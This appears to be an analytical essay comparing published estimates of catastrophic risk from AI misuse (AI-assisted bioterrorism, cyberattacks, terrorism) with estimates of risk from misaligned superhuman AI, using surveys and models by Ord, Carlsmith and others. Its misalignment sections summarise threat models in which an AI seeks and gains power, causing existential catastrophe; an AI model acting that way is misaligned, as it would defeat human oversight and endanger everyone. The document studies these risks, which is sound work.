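The 1.5% figure is close to an estimate of the risk if AI capability stopped improving, but it is probably too high for models at o3's level. Experts who imagined AI matching top virologists by early 2026 could reasonably have expected much better models by 2028, and their answers may include the risk from those later models.

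A later survey gives another reason to doubt the 1.5%. Before the results of the laboratory trial with beginners came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the risk in 2028. By then o3 had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%, yet their median estimate was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results. Some may not have known about o3's score, and others may have doubted that a written test mattered so much.

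For existing models, a range of 0.2% to 1.5% a year therefore seems reasonable. The lower figure reflects a trial of mid-2025 models, so it may be too low for models from late 2026. Individual forecasters disagree much more widely than this range suggests. In the later survey's first round, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds a similar increase with a simple model of lone attackers. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add an average of 12,000 deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. No published trial has shown that existing AI models give graduates this much help.

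### Cyberattacks, measured in dollars

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to the sabotage of large infrastructure. Each model estimates the expected yearly loss:

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Because the four factors are multiplied together, the expected loss would roughly double if AI raised each of them by 20%.

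The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using records of past attacks. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers' AI could solve particular problems in two hacking tests. Each estimate had a range of uncertainty, and a computer sampled repeatedly from those ranges to produce a range of possible losses.

In seven of the nine cases, the models estimated higher losses with the best AI of autumn 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, than without AI. Estimated losses from phishing increased the most. The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these two results partly to how the estimates were made, so the results are weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

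Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one risk model, which covers ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Both the human experts and Claude made estimates for the ransomware model, and the humans expected a much larger increase in losses. If the humans were right, the other eight models may understate the effect of AI.

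The two infrastructure risk models are the most relevant to catastrophe. In the simulated experts' estimates, 2025 AI couldn't yet give meaningful help with sophisticated break-ins at large facilities, but AI able to solve every problem in the two tests probably could. 2026-level AI is much better at hacking, so the paper's results for "current" AI are out of date. Murray and colleagues warn that their results "should not be interpreted as a forecast". The risk models measure economic damage, so they don't give the chance of an attack that kills many people.

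### Predicting the first major attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that the first major attack has happened and work backwards to find its likely causes. They look for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack may occur.

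In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defines a major event as a terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. After an attack, investigators could check what kind of model was used, so the prediction is easier to test than most earlier warnings.

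Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but gives no probability. He thinks large attacks on important infrastructure may not require models much more powerful than Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, freezing capabilities at their late-2026 level would leave that danger in place. He expects an open model with similar hacking ability by around Christmas 2026. He is less certain about biology, where less research is public.

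The threshold is far below most definitions of catastrophe. An attack that killed 51 people would meet it, while the epidemic in the biorisk study would kill at least 2,000 times as many.

### Surveys that separate misuse from loss of control

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI specialists in autumn 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked the specialists how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, first if nobody took new precautions and then if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective ones. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

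| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

The specialists rated deliberate misuse as slightly more likely than misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The two aren't fully separate, because the category "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from either source.

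Financial loss alone could meet the threshold, so these percentages are not the chances of a million deaths. In the bioterrorism model, 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, a million deaths would equal more than $8 trillion, over 80 times the financial threshold.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) suggests that the specialists' estimates are also high for other reasons. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its expert panel about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Together, these imply a roughly 15% chance by 2031.

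The specialists Saeri surveyed gave a higher figure, 21%, for weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Possible damage to democracy or other intangible harm may explain part of the difference. Selection could explain more of it, because some specialists volunteered and each rated only the risks in their own field, which they may worry about more than other people do.

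The institute's survey also contains the nearest thing to a forecast for frozen capability. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years:

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Only the slow scenario's estimate for 2030 comes close to the risk if AI capabilities stopped advancing, because estimates for later dates include decades in which superhuman AI could arrive, even if progress is slow until 2030. The 2030 estimate works out to about 0.02% a year for a disaster that kills roughly 800 million people. It may be too low for existing models, because agents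 can already do some work that takes a person several hours.

### Estimates for superhuman misalignment

The best-known estimates of the risk from misaligned superhuman AI predate every model in current use. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was 5% by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% the following year. He reached the first figure by multiplying the chances of six steps:

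0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's estimate multiplies six probabilities. The first is the chance that people will be able to build AI with the power-conferring skills, planning and strategic understanding he considers dangerous. The others are the chances that people would have strong incentives to build it, that a safe version would be much harder to build, that it would seek power, that it would succeed, and that the result would be an existential catastrophe. If existing models lack the necessary skills, a freeze at current capability levels would reduce the first probability to zero, so the estimate would assign no risk to existing models.

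Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in 2023, estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert gave roughly 3%, the figure Saeri and colleagues cite, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. These estimates cover extinction through any use of AI but exclude permanent dictatorship, so they measure something slightly different from Ord's and Carlsmith's.

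### Working the comparison

The table below converts the yearly chances of an epidemic into chances over ten years, assuming the years are independent. Comparing these with the risk from misalignment also requires an assumption about how often such an epidemic would be existential. The table uses 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, both guesses.

| Yearly chance | Over ten years | Existential if 1 in 1,000 | Existential if 1 in 100 |
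|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (baseline) | 3% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 1.5% (AI matches top virologists) | 14% | 0.014% | 0.14% |
| 0.4% (with safeguards) | 4% | 0.004% | 0.04% |

People could cause an epidemic without AI, so AI adds only the difference between 14% and 3%, or 11 percentage points. The existential risk it adds over ten years is then between 0.011% and 0.11%.

Even 1 in 1,000 may be too high. Covid-19 has killed at least seven million people, about 70 times the study's threshold, and came nowhere near ending civilisation. RAND's work on extinction also suggests survivors would be hard to eliminate. But an engineered disease could be much deadlier than Covid, and an epidemic could make a later disaster harder to survive.

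For misalignment, the published figures can be spread evenly over the years they cover:

| Estimate | Published figure | Average per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% in a century | 1% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% by 2070 | 1% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% by 2070 | Over 2% |
| Tournament, AI experts | 3% by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.4% by 2100 | 0.05% |

If Ord's figure is right, superhuman misalignment is about ten to a hundred times as great an existential risk as AI-assisted epidemics. The two risks would be equal only if about one in eleven epidemics that killed more than 100,000 people were existential, which is very hard to believe. The superforecasters' figure of 0.05%, however, is within the range for epidemics, so someone who trusts it could reasonably consider the two risks similar.

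The risk is spread evenly over time only for convenience. The risk of misalignment would be close to zero until somebody built a superhuman system, and could then rise suddenly. The epidemic figure also depends on the 1.5% forecast. If the true yearly chance with existing models is 0.3% or less, as the later survey suggests, AI adds little or nothing to the baseline.

### Counting deaths or permanent loss

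The ranking of the routes also depends on what one counts. The table below compares three routes over ten years. The epidemic row uses the extra 11 percentage points and the 1.4 million deaths implied by the bioterrorism model. The dictatorship row is invented, and its 0.1% is probably too high, since existing AI doesn't appear able to make a dictatorship permanent. The misalignment row uses Ord's figure and assumes that everyone dies.

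| Route | Chance | Expected deaths | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted epidemic | 11% | 155,000 | 0.011–0.11% |
| Permanent world dictatorship, one million killed | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Superhuman misalignment | 1% | 80 million | 1% |

Of the two routes to catastrophe with existing models, an epidemic would cause 155 times as many expected deaths as a permanent dictatorship. But the dictatorship would be at least about as likely to cause a permanent loss, because by definition nobody could undo it. A government that wanted to save lives over the next decade would therefore concentrate on disease, while one concerned mainly with humanity's long-term future might give equal attention to preventing permanent dictatorship.

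Misalignment ranks first on both measures in this table, though people often treat it as a long-term concern. It would fall below the epidemic in expected deaths only if its chance over the ten years were less than about 1 in 50,000. Someone almost certain that superhuman AI is more than a decade away could believe the chance is that low, and a lasting freeze would guarantee that it is. The case for ranking misuse first based on near-term deaths therefore depends heavily on when superhuman AI arrives.

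Cyberattacks and infrastructure accidents are missing from the table because no published model estimates their chance of killing very many people. Forecasters do expect them to cause smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the causes forecasters most often expected for an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into infrastructure. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, although it may be more likely to kill millions.

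### Small panels and borrowed numbers

Many of these estimates come from a few dozen people or fewer. Only 17 virologists took part in the later biorisk survey. As a group, they expected 40% of beginners with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks, while superforecasters expected 16% and the actual figure was 5%. Their expertise evidently didn't make the virologists good at predicting what beginners could do, but this was a single result, and differences between such small groups could be due to chance.

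People may also base their answers on a number they have already seen (*anchoring*). Saeri and colleagues showed participants the group's earlier answers and filled in each person's previous ratings before asking for revisions. In the later biorisk survey, forecasts moved much closer together after participants saw the trial results and one another's answers. Participants may have learned something or simply moved towards the group, and it isn't possible to tell which from the survey.

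A question's wording can also confuse the people who report the results. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the expert panel used in the 2026 survey, describe an error in how the institute presented an early question that involved predicting other people's answers. The institute corrected its report.

Adding up the probabilities for each route would be a mistake, because the routes overlap and can share causes. An AI-designed pathogen could count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", and a race between companies could make several disasters more likely at once. Saeri's specialists gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a high chance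 of at least one catastrophe.

### Harms nobody listed

A survey can only cover the disasters its designers thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Nobody can give a separate probability to an event in the last group. People who judge future risks only from past experience will also leave out the catastrophes that have been imagined but not seen.

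Their remedy is to have one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance specialists estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The US government has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a specified street corner in Atlanta, with details as fine as the wind speed. The teams should be separate because writers may come to believe their own scenarios, and a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. The exercise could therefore lower some estimates as well as reveal missing risks.

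Carpenter and colleagues accept that this process can't remove all the uncertainty. Ord dealt with the same problem by adding a separate allowance for unforeseen human-caused risks of one in 30 over a century, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics. Nobody has published a comparable allowance for existing AI. Even under a freeze, people would keep finding uses for these models that no earlier list included.
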